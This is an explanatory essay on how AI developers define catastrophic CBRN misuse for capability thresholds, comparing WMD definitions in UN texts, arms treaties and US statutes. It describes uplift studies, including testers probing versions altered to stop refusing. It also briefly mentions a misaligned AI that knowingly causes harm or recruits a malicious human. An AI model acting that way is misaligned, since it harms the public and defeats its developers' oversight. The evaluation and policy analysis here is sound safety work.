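# Weapons of mass destruction and the definition of catastrophic AI misuse

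## Four classes of weapon and what an AI capability threshold is

Before releasing large AI models, the companies that develop them test whether the models could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. To report whether a model is catastrophically dangerous, testers need a definition of catastrophe, and published definitions differ widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, used attack scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register classifies an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google,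 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophic outcome.

Most developers have avoided choosing a number by borrowing a list of weapons. "Weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) is a legal and diplomatic term. A United Nations commission defined it in 1948, and the National Defense University's *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012) identifies alternative definitions. AI safety documents more often use the initials CBRN, for the four classes on most lists of such weapons: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A list of this kind is a definition by type, which covers a weapon regardless of how much harm it does, while a definition by effect depends on how much harm a weapon or event can do.

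### How the four classes do harm

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and it kills by blast, heat and radiation. A single one can destroy a city centre. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. The main obstacle for a terrorist group is getting the material, because making plutonium or highly enriched uranium requires industrial facilities that in practice only states have. The National Research Council's *Nuclear and Radiological Threats* (2002) lists weapons stolen from a state and improvised devices that terrorists build from stolen or diverted material.

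Radiological weapons harm people through radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) separates devices that disperse radioactive material (a "dirty bomb" does this with ordinary explosive) from devices that expose people to a radiation source. The obstacle is again getting the material, which the US Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* calls the necessary ingredient of a dispersal device. But radioactive sources are much easier to get than enriched uranium because hospitals and factories use them. The likely death toll is also much smaller than from a nuclear weapon. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source; the accident killed four people and contaminated about 250.

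Chemical weapons act by poisoning. The attacker needs regulated ingredients, suitable equipment and the skill to use both safely. Harm depends heavily on how much of the substance reaches people, so a large attack also requires enough of it and a way to deliver it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained chemists and its own production plant, released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and sent thousands to hospital.

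Biological weapons have the widest range of outcomes. The class includes living organisms that cause disease, and toxins such as ricin, which organisms produce but which cannot multiply. It is the only one of the four classes in which some agents can reproduce and spread from person to person after release. Anthrax, which does not normally pass between people, killed five Americans when someone mailed it in letters in 2001. The natural influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions. Access to pathogens and equipment matters, but so does hands-on laboratory skill, much of which is not written down.

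A language model can supply knowledge and advice but not materials such as uranium, so its help seems to matter most where skill is the main obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which one 2025 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also reports that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still stand in the way of novices. A novice has at most basic technical training in the relevant science, while an expert has advanced training or practice in it. One dispute about where thresholds should lie is how far the difficulty of obtaining material settles the question for nuclear and radiological weapons.

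### Misuse, uplift and threat models

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm against that intent, and from mistakes, in which the system does not know its outputs will cause harm. If a model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and vents toxic gas, the deaths result from a mistake rather than misuse, even though a chemical caused them. Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment, such as the paper's example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human.

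Chin sorts AI risks by several dimensions, including intent, competence and whether the source is a human or an AI. In this scheme, CBRN risk is intentional, human and competent, where "competent" means that the harm occurs because the model works well. The improvements developers make to reduce accidents therefore also make a model more useful to an attacker.

Testers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. A model that repeats a textbook account of nerve agents gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook.

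To measure uplift, Gupta and colleagues compared attack plans written by three groups of non-experts. The first group had a search engine and no model, the second had the model from the start, and the third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan scored its steps for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written from scratch with the model and without it. "Revisionist" uplift is the change in the third group's plans between the two days, which measures how much the model helps improve an existing plan.

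Nobody in an uplift study builds a weapon. Weapons treaties and national security law limit what researchers may try, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The results therefore cover only plans or proxy tasks, and somebody has to judge what they imply about weapons.

Before running a study, testers need a threat model, a written description of who would misuse the model, for what purpose, with what resources and by what steps. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the use of a biological weapon, and ask how AI might enable it, or start with something the model does well and ask how people could abuse it. As Chin points out, the term "threat model" implies a threat actor, so it fits misuse better than accidents.

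### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. Developers could instead base thresholds on computing power or risk, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the options. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because small models can have harmful abilities and large ones may have none. A limit on risk, expressed as the probability and size of a harm, comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators can set such limits because they have long records of failures, which AI developers lack. Capability is a middle option, less direct than risk but testable now. In a further variant, the developer starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and assesses whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario leading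 to one of them.

A developer need not abandon a model that crosses a capability threshold. In the arrangement that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the next question is whether the model is acceptable with safeguards in place. This is an "if-then" rule, under which the developer must take a given precaution if the model has a given ability. Developers can write such a rule years before any model meets the condition.

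### From wording to decision

A threshold's wording determines which weapons, people and harms it covers. The developer uses this scope to write a threat model, and testers use the threat model to work out which abilities to look for. They choose tasks that stand in for those abilities and decide what score would be worrying. The results, which may be inconclusive, then determine whether the developer adds safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a much weaker finding than showing that the models gave such help.

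In a hypothetical case, a small developer, Alder, promises to withhold any model that gives a novice significant help in making a biological weapon able to kill 1,000 people. Alder's tester recruits people who have taken one college biology course, gives half of them the model and half a search engine, and sets everyone a harmless laboratory task. Then, late in drafting, an editor changes "biological" to "radiological" in the promise. The laboratory task is now useless, so the tester has to recruit people who know a little about radiation and ask them for written plans instead. Specialists in radiation and policing grade the plans, mainly on whether the attacker could get past the controls on radioactive material. Alder's model might pass one of these tests and fail the other, and a filter based on the biology test would screen for the wrong questions.

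*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of models that anyone can download, has a section on CBRN weapons and explosives. Its threat model is a moderately sophisticated attacker building a weapon at home. It therefore excludes biological weapons, because they require specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, because such a person would struggle to get the components, assemble them and prepare them for delivery. The testers examined the output of versions altered to stop refusing requests. They found no recipe sufficient for household assembly and nothing beyond what is already on the web, and they judged the models safe to release. The exclusions may be reasonable for a medium-sized model, and the report calls such tests important for frontier models. But the result is not evidence about biological weapons, even though the section's heading includes them.

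The steps of an attack can also vary with the class of weapon. Gupta and colleagues asked participants to plan the production of chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but their nuclear scenario instead involved transport and an international border crossing. "Nuclear uplift" in that study therefore means something closer to help with smuggling than help with building a bomb, though a reader who saw only the word "nuclear" would probably assume the opposite.

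### The five parts of a threshold definition

Any threshold definition has five parts: weapon class, actor, kind of help, baseline for comparison and harm floor. The harm floor is the number of deaths, injuries or dollars in damage below which an event does not count as catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) uses a similar division for biology alone: uplift, how much uplift is "significant", baseline, the actor's expertise and real-world feasibility. A definition that covers other weapons too must also specify the weapon class and harm floor.

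| Part | Question | Gupta and colleagues | *Apertus 1.5* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon class | Which weapons count? | All four CBRN classes | CBRN and explosives, minus biological and nuclear |
| Actor | Who would misuse the model? | People with minimal training in a relevant science | A moderately sophisticated attacker working at home |
| Kind of help | What must the model do for them? | Materially improve attack plans | Supply knowledge of how to build the weapon |
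| Baseline | Compared with what? | Search engines and other public tools | What is already on the web |
| Harm floor | How much harm? | 100 casualties | "Indiscriminate" weapons |

Changing any part of a threshold can change the verdict on the same model. On the actor, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members all agreed only about measuring help to low-skilled people. Several also set thresholds for help to experts, which require different tests. The kind of help includes its amount, usually described as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The members had no shared numerical definition of these words, so each used its own judgement.

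How much uplift a model appears to provide depends on the baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and other developers used whatever was available at the time of testing. A fixed baseline keeps the standard constant but doesn't account for tools released later. If the baseline is updated, a series of models can each add a little danger without any of them crossing a threshold, until the total is large. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its model's contribution to biological weapons as immaterial relative to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The same performance might have looked like substantial uplift when compared with the internet of 2021.

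Setting the harm floor means choosing a unit as well as a number. Casualties ordinarily include the injured, so the Tokyo attack would easily exceed a floor of 100 casualties but fall far short of one of 1,000 deaths.

Disputes about how wide a threshold should be are mostly about which weapon classes it should cover and the minimum harm it should require. There are three main positions: that thresholds should cover only biological and chemical weapons, that they should cover all four CBRN classes, or that they should cover any means of causing harm above a stated scale, whatever the weapon.

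## How treaties define weapons of mass destruction

The four classes on most AI developers' lists (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) also appear in a 1948 United Nations definition. Its drafters wrote it to divide work between two committees, and they gave no figure for how much destruction counts as mass destruction. Later treaties covered the classes one at a time and defined them in different ways or not at all.

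### From the 1945 declaration to the 1948 definition

Martin (2012), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, traces the term to 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. In a joint declaration on the atomic bomb that day, President Harry Truman and prime ministers Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada proposed a UN commission to plan, among other things, the elimination of atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, claimed to have written the phrase and said it was meant to cover biological weapons too.

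The General Assembly repeated the formula in January 1946, and in December it added weapons adaptable to mass destruction "now or in the future". By 1947 the UN had an Atomic Energy Commission and a Commission for Conventional Armaments. Members of the latter set out to define weapons of mass destruction because they needed to know which weapons fell outside their mandate. They only had to separate the work of the two commissions, which is easier than separating catastrophic harm from ordinary harm.

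TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reported that Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, wanted to define weapons of mass destruction by their effect, covering any invention that could kill and destroy as much as a disaster such as a flood or an earthquake. But a flood can kill ten people or a hundred thousand, so delegates would still have had to argue about how severe a disaster to use as the standard.

On 12 August 1948 the Commission instead adopted an open-ended definition of weapons of mass destruction. It included "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons. The Soviet Union, which wanted the UN to handle atomic and conventional disarmament together, voted against the resolution.

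By the 1970s Soviet policy had changed, and Moscow was campaigning for a treaty against new types of weapons of mass destruction. In 1977 the General Assembly accepted the 1948 definition in Resolution 32/84. *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), a yearbook chapter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that the Commission had foreseen the possibility of new types in 1948.

### What the 1948 wording covers

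The definition classifies atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons by type rather than by how many people they kill. It includes all atomic and radioactive weapons, so a small nuclear device counts, as does a radiological weapon that contaminates a single street and kills nobody. Chemical and biological weapons count only if they are "lethal", which excludes a gas that leaves people helpless for a day, however many people breathe it. "Lethal" describes the kind of weapon, not the number of deaths, so one shell of nerve agent counts even if it could kill only five people.

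The clause on future weapons defines them by their effect, and it is hard to apply. A new weapon can qualify by comparison with the atomic bomb "or other weapons mentioned above", which differ enormously in the harm they do. Very few inventions could match the tens of thousands of deaths at Hiroshima, but many could match a radiological device that did no more harm than the Goiânia accident, which killed four people. The Commission also did not say whether "destructive effect" means deaths, damage to property or both. It can hardly mean damage to buildings alone, because biological weapons cause none.

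The clause on new weapons in the 1948 definition covers only those "developed in the future", so the definition excludes ordinary explosives. In 1995 a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, many times more than the sarin attack in Tokyo had killed a month earlier, but only the sarin was a weapon of mass destruction under the 1948 wording. Governments have never agreed that any new class of weapon meets the clause, and whether a severe cyberattack could meet it remains in dispute.

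### Biological and chemical weapons

Dangerous biological and chemical materials often have peaceful uses, and the 1948 list did not help later treaty drafters deal with this problem. Doctors inject botulinum toxin to treat muscle disorders, and water companies disinfect with chlorine. A treaty that banned such substances by name would disrupt medicine and industry, and it still would not cover whatever a weapons programme invented next.

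The drafters adopted the general purpose criterion, which bans biological agents and toxic chemicals unless someone holds them for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) applies this criterion to biology. The parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, 189 states have joined the treaty, the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

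The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) puts the criterion into its definition of a weapon. Article II, in the text published by the OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes are:

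- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful uses;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The condition on types and quantities lets inspectors compare a stated purpose with physical evidence. A defence laboratory can keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks. If it kept several tonnes, inspectors could tell that the quantity was too large for protective work, even if its director claimed otherwise.

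Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers the parts of a weapon "together or separately", so a drum of agent and an empty shell designed for it each count as a chemical weapon. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that bombs and artillery shells containing toxic chemicals, which are what people commonly picture, are only a small portion of what the convention prohibits.

The convention also has schedules, which list chemicals for inspection purposes but do not limit the definition. The criterion covers a new poison made for use in war even if no schedule lists it. Inspectors still need the schedules because they must decide which chemicals to look for before they can look for intent in a factory.

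Neither convention requires a weapon to be lethal. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals. An incapacitating gas for battlefield use is therefore a chemical weapon under the convention, but not a weapon of mass destruction under the 1948 definition.

Toxins fall under both the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers them whatever their origin or method of production, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers every toxic chemical on similar terms. Ricin, a poison from the castor bean, is thus both a biological and a chemical weapon if someone holds it for hostile purposes. In The Trench's *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (4)*, disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders welcomes this double coverage because it closes a legal loophole.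 An AI developer with different thresholds for biology and chemistry must decide which one applies to ricin.

Purpose also determines whether some borderline weapons count as chemical weapons. Incendiary weapons and military smoke both rely on chemical reactions and may give off poisonous fumes. Zanders explains in The Trench that they would become chemical weapons only if someone used them for their toxic effects. He notes that many people nevertheless assume that white phosphorus and depleted uranium munitions are chemical weapons.

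### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (1968) does not define a nuclear weapon. It defines only a "nuclear-weapon State", as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. The omission matters less because the treaty bars all other parties from having nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", so a government cannot avoid the ban by claiming that its device is for a civil purpose such as digging canals. Inspectors also check nuclear material rather than finished weapons, under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

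The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), formally the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, defines a nuclear weapon in Article 5 as any device that is "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" and has characteristics appropriate for warlike use. The definition sets no minimum yield, and it excludes a missile or aircraft that carries the device if the two can be separated. The requirement about warlike use mattered in practice because Article 18 allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in weapons.

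No treaty bans states from having radiological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed one in 1979 at the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. Their draft covered devices, other than nuclear explosives, designed to cause harm by spreading radioactive material. Negotiators never finished it, partly because some governments also wanted to ban attacks on nuclear power stations. However, the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (2005) obliges its parties to make it a crime for individuals to possess radioactive material, or a device that disperses it, with intent to kill or seriously injure.

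The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* also addresses private groups, but it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It prohibits states from giving any form of support to "non-State actors" who try to obtain or use these weapons, and defines such actors as individuals or entities not acting under the lawful authority of a state. Many AI threat models involve these actors, but an AI developer that copied the resolution's list of weapons would leave out radiological devices.

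| Class | Main treaty | What the treaty does | How it defines the weapon | Named in Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, including toxins | Biological Weapons Convention | Bans the weapons for all parties | By purpose, with no list of agents | Yes |
| Chemical, including toxins | Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans the weapons for all parties | By purpose, with lists for inspection | Yes |
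| Nuclear, worldwide | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bars parties other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from having them | No definition | Yes |
| Nuclear, in Latin America | Treaty of Tlatelolco | Bans the weapons within the region | By what the device can do and its suitability for war | Yes |
| Radiological | None for states' weapons | No ban | No treaty definition in force for states' weapons | No |

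None of these treaties sets a minimum level of harm. Zanders argues in The Trench that their definitions differ because their inspection systems differ. Negotiators tend to define a weapon by its purpose when a treaty has to cover civilian industry, and to write long technical lists when it covers only military equipment. A 1991 strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, came with definitions of 124 terms. If Zanders is right, an AI developer that copies a treaty's wording adopts a definition designed for a particular kind of inspection, which may have little in common with testing a model.

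### The dispute over the term

In 2004 a British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, chaired by Lord Butler, considered whether the term was worth using. The reviewers had some sympathy with the view that people used it in so many ways that it confused readers instead of informing them. The British and American governments had justified the invasion of Iraq a year earlier largely by citing such weapons.

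Zanders goes further in The Trench, saying that the expression has no international legal definition. He writes that diplomats generally understand it to mean nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological arms, but popular usage can stretch it to explosives, missiles, cyber weapons or any weapon used to kill large numbers of people. He does not think naming the classes solves the problem, because each class then needs its own definition. The General Assembly had called a conference to negotiate a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons "and other weapons of mass destruction", and his concern was that inspectors in such a zone would need to know what to look for.

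Seth Carus, who wrote the National Defense University study of the term's definitions, defends the 1948 definition. He argues that states have used it in diplomacy for decades and that treaty obligations now depend on it. The Outer Space Treaty (1967) forbids states to put nuclear weapons or any other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and the Seabed Treaty (1971) forbids them to place such weapons on the ocean floor. Neither treaty defines the term, so if its meaning expanded to include large conventional bombs, governments would be subject to a ban they never negotiated.

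Carus is more persuasive about what the words mean in those treaties. Zanders is right that no treaty sets out the 1948 text as a binding definition, but lawyers interpreting an undefined term look for evidence of what the parties meant, and the UN's own definition is strong evidence. It establishes which classes of weapon belong on the list but not how much destruction a new weapon must cause, so Carus's defence is weakest for the future-weapons clause.

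If an AI developer uses "weapons of mass destruction" in a policy without citing the settled 1948 definition, readers may assume a different meaning, such as the much wider one in United States criminal law. Writing "CBRN" makes the list of classes clear, but Zanders's objection still applies because the developer still hasn't said what counts as a chemical or radiological weapon.

### Applying the treaties to AI models

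The treaty definitions cover weapons that people make with an AI model's help, but they do not directly cover the model, which is not a biological agent, a toxic chemical or an explosive device. States that join the biological and chemical weapons conventions must also outlaw these weapons at home, so a person who makes a nerve agent for an attack commits a crime whether or not a model helped. A developer applying a capability threshold, however, must make a decision about the model before anyone has misused it.

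The general purpose criterion fits that decision badly. A model that can explain why a virus culture failed has the same ability whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist is asking, so a developer applying the criterion has to consider either its own purpose or its users' purposes. Nearly every commercial model passes if the developer's purpose is what counts, since companies build them for peaceful uses. The developer cannot know all its users' purposes before release, and may never learn them once people can download the model and run it on their own computers.

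The condition on types and quantities also has no obvious equivalent for AI models. Inspectors can weigh a stock of nerve agent and ask why a laboratory needs so much, but a model's ability has no physical quantity and is not used up when the model answers questions. The closest substitutes are probably the kind of help the model gives and the number of people who can get it.

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical developer in the earlier example, finds that its model gives novices substantial help with dangerous pathogens. It could offer the unrestricted version to a vaccine laboratory whose identity and safety licences it has checked, and put filters on the public version. It could also refuse to answer if the laboratory asked how to spread a pathogen through a city, since vaccine work doesn't require that. Alder would then be applying something close to the general purpose criterion. The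 laboratory's work would be the permitted purpose, and limits on answers and access would take the place of limits on types and quantities. But Alder would be applying the criterion to customers and their questions, and the tests that showed the model to be dangerous would still have measured only its ability.

For that first step, the Treaty of Tlatelolco is a closer precedent, because its definition depends on what a device can do and is suited to, regardless of its owner's intent. This approach works for nuclear explosives because they have few civilian uses, but it would work badly as a ban on biological knowledge, most of which is useful in medicine. AI developers can still start from what a model can do, because a capability threshold, unlike the treaty, need not lead to a ban.

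The Chemical Weapons Convention also includes a measure of ability, production capacity, which it defines as the amount of a specific chemical that a facility could make in a year. The standard figure is the output under conditions optimised for maximum quantity, which the operator demonstrates in test runs. The definition of a weapons production facility exempts plants that can synthesise less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals. AI testers follow similar reasoning when they try to get a model's best performance rather than its typical performance. However, they have no unit comparable to tonnes of a chemical for measuring a model's help with an attack.

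The treaties also have rules about helping others to get weapons, and these come closest to the idea of uplift. Article I of the NPT bars nuclear-weapon states from assisting other states "in any way" to make nuclear weapons, and the biological and chemical conventions have comparable clauses. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 extends the principle to private groups by ruling out "any form of support" for their attempts to get these weapons. An AI developer could hardly adopt so strict a standard, because a model that explains basic chemistry gives some help to a would-be poisoner, just as a school textbook does. Developers therefore add words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which the treaties do not define.

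Resolution 1540 also requires states to control "related materials", a term that covers more than physical goods. The UN Security Council defines them as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. They count only if a relevant treaty or international arrangement covers them, or if a national control list includes them. A government that wanted to treat a model as related material could try to add it to its own list. Zanders points out in The Trench that the scope of the term may vary from one UN member to another. The same model could therefore be controlled in one country but not in another.

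None of these texts gives much help to a developer trying to set a minimum level of harm. The 1948 definition refers to scale only in its clause on future weapons, which uses the word "comparable" and gives no number. A government can breach the Biological Weapons Convention with a single flask if it has no peaceful justification for the contents. A ban on possession can be that strict because nobody with a legitimate reason to hold the material loses anything. When a developer withholds a model, by contrast, doctors and chemists lose a tool they could have put to good use, so the developer has to decide how much potential harm would justify that loss.

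## How United States law defines weapons of mass destruction

The treaties set no minimum level of harm for a weapon of mass destruction. Some American statutes set one without giving a number, while another covers even a single hand grenade. In *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, Del Terzo and Dunne (2025) find at least four definitions in federal statutes, some based on the type of weapon and others on its effect. A definition by type can include a weapon able to kill only one person, which a definition by effect excludes.

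### Four statutory definitions

The widest definition is in section 2332a of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, which contains the federal criminal law. Congress passed the section in 1994, and it now punishes anyone who uses a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or who threatens, attempts or conspires to use one. It covers four kinds of weapon:

- any "destructive device" under federal firearms law, which includes bombs, grenades and mines;
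- any weapon "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury" through toxic or poisonous chemicals or their precursors;
- any weapon involving a biological agent, a toxin or a vector (something that carries an agent or toxin to its victim);
- any weapon designed to release radiation or radioactivity at a level dangerous to human life.

This definition sets no minimum level of harm. A person can commit the offence by threatening to blow up an empty building. Deaths can affect the sentence, because a court can impose the death penalty only if somebody dies.

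Congress has revised the section several times. The 1994 text referred to "poison gas" and "a disease organism", and amendments in 1996 and 2002 replaced those phrases with the present wording on chemicals and biological agents. From 1998 to 2004 the offence, which is the main federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction, excluded chemical weapons, which are on almost every list of such weapons but had their own criminal statute.

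Section 2302 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the title on national defence, comes from a 1996 law on preparing emergency services for terrorist attacks. It defines weapons of mass destruction as those intended or able to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" through toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. Congress never specified what number is significant. The definition omits explosives. It also omits toxins, so ricin could qualify only as a toxic chemical, whereas section 2332a groups it with biological weapons. The chapter is inconsistent about explosives. Section 2313 makes a Defense Department official responsible for coordinating help with threats that include "high-yield explosives", but the matching duty for the Energy Department covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

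In 2008 Congress extended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to foreign groups that spread weapons of mass destruction, and so had to define the term again. The new definition, in section 1801(p) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, includes explosive and incendiary devices only if they are designed, intended or able to cause "a mass casualty incident". Chemical, biological and radiological weapons must be designed, intended or able to harm "a significant number of persons", but Congress defined neither that phrase nor "mass casualty incident".

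The shortest definition is in *50 U.S.C. § 2902* (2020), which Congress wrote in 2007 for programmes against proliferation. It lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the materials used to make them, so a drum of a chemical ingredient can count as a "weapon of mass destruction" before anyone has made a weapon from it. The definition sets no minimum level of harm and does not mention radiological weapons.

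The four definitions give different answers for simple hypothetical weapons:

| Hypothetical weapon | 2332a (crime) | 2302 (emergency preparation) | 1801(p) (surveillance) | 2902 (non-proliferation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenade able to kill two people | Yes | No | No | No |
| Truck bomb able to kill hundreds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nerve agent device able to kill one person | Yes | No | No | Yes |
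| Dirty bomb able to injure hundreds by radiation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Nuclear bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the nuclear bomb meets all four definitions, but only section 2902 contains the word "nuclear". The other three include nuclear weapons because these weapons release radiation or, under some definitions, because they explode.

Some of this variation is reasonable. Prosecutors need categories they can prove in court, and it would be odd to acquit a bomber because his device could have killed only four people. Investigators asking to monitor a foreign group cannot know how many people its weapon might kill, so a loose phrase such as "a significant number" may suit them better than a figure. Congress also limited each definition to a particular section or chapter. Problems arise when someone uses the term "weapon of mass destruction" outside its statute without considering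 what that definition was for.

### Official definitions and the Pentagon's mistake

Seth Carus, in his National Defense University study, counted more than 50 official definitions of weapons of mass destruction. He sorted them into six families:

- nuclear, biological and chemical weapons;
- CBRN weapons, which adds radiological weapons to those three;
- CBRN weapons and high explosives;
- CBRN weapons able to cause mass destruction or mass casualties;
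- weapons of any class, CBRN or not, able to cause mass destruction or mass casualties;
- weapons of mass destruction "or effect", which can include ways of causing massive disruption, such as cyberattacks.

The first three families define weapons by type, the fourth combines a list with a test of effect, and the last two depend on effect alone. Section 2902 fits the first family, section 2332a is closest to the third, and section 2302 belongs in the fourth. Section 1801(p) is harder to place because it applies a test of effect to explosives as well as CBRN weapons.

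The Defense Department has changed its definition, and Carus's account of why is useful to anyone drafting a threshold. The 1998 wording in the department's dictionary covered weapons capable of a high order of destruction or of killing large numbers of people, including high explosives. This probably seemed harmless until 2005, when the Secretary of Defense gave US Strategic Command the lead in combating weapons of mass destruction. Armies use high explosives in nearly all their bombs and shells, so a literal reading would have put almost all US forces within that command's remit, which nobody had intended.

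In 2009 the department returned to a definition that lists types of weapon. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) gives the wording, which was still in the department's dictionary ten years later. The definition covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that can cause mass casualties or "a high order of destruction". It excludes a missile or other means of delivery if that is separable from the weapon.

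The list excludes ordinary artillery, and the test of effect excludes small poisonings. However, the department gave no figure for "mass casualties" and did not define "a high order of destruction". It is therefore unclear whether a dirty bomb that made a business district unusable for a year without seriously hurting anyone would qualify, although it would under the 1948 UN definition.

The 1998 definition had little effect until someone attached a duty to it. AI developers attach duties to their capability thresholds, so adding a class of weapon to a threshold's wording can commit them to a new set of tests and filters, whether or not the drafters considered that.

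### McVeigh and Bond

Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, seven months after Congress passed section 2332a. Del Terzo and Dunne note that prosecutors charged him with using a weapon of mass destruction, and a jury convicted him in 1997. Unlike the 1948 definition, section 2332a covered his truck bomb, because it includes destructive devices such as bombs. The scale of the attack was legally irrelevant, though it made the label sound natural. Del Terzo and Dunne report that courts have applied the same provision to people who possessed pipe bombs.

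In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply another broad definition literally. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229 of the criminal code, which Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

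Section 229 uses the convention's general purpose criterion, and Bond had no permitted purpose for her chemicals, so under the plain words of the statute she had used a chemical weapon.

All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, argued that the states normally deal with local assaults and that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to take over that work. He added that nobody in ordinary conversation would call what Bond did a use of chemical weapons. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the text plainly covered her but that Congress had no power to punish such conduct.

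Scalia's reading is closer to the statute's words, but Roberts identified a real problem with moving a treaty definition into criminal law. The convention's negotiators wanted a broad definition because a government might hide a weapons programme behind civilian chemistry. The same breadth lets prosecutors treat a quarrel between neighbours as a chemical weapons case. The majority distinguished Bond's conduct from terrorism, assassination and the use of chemicals that could severely harm many people, but it did not specify how many victims or which chemicals would make a case serious enough.

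### The fentanyl order

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use for pain relief and that drug traffickers sell illegally. On 15 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14367, which designated illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction. According to Jacobson (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, no earlier president had classified a narcotic this way.

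Trump (2025), in *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, calls illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and puts a lethal dose at two milligrams. His order defines illicit fentanyl as fentanyl made, distributed or held for distribution in violation of federal drug law, so a hospital's supply is exempt. This resembles the general purpose criterion in that the same substance changes category depending on how people use it, but the order's test is a violation of drug law rather than intent to use the drug as a weapon.

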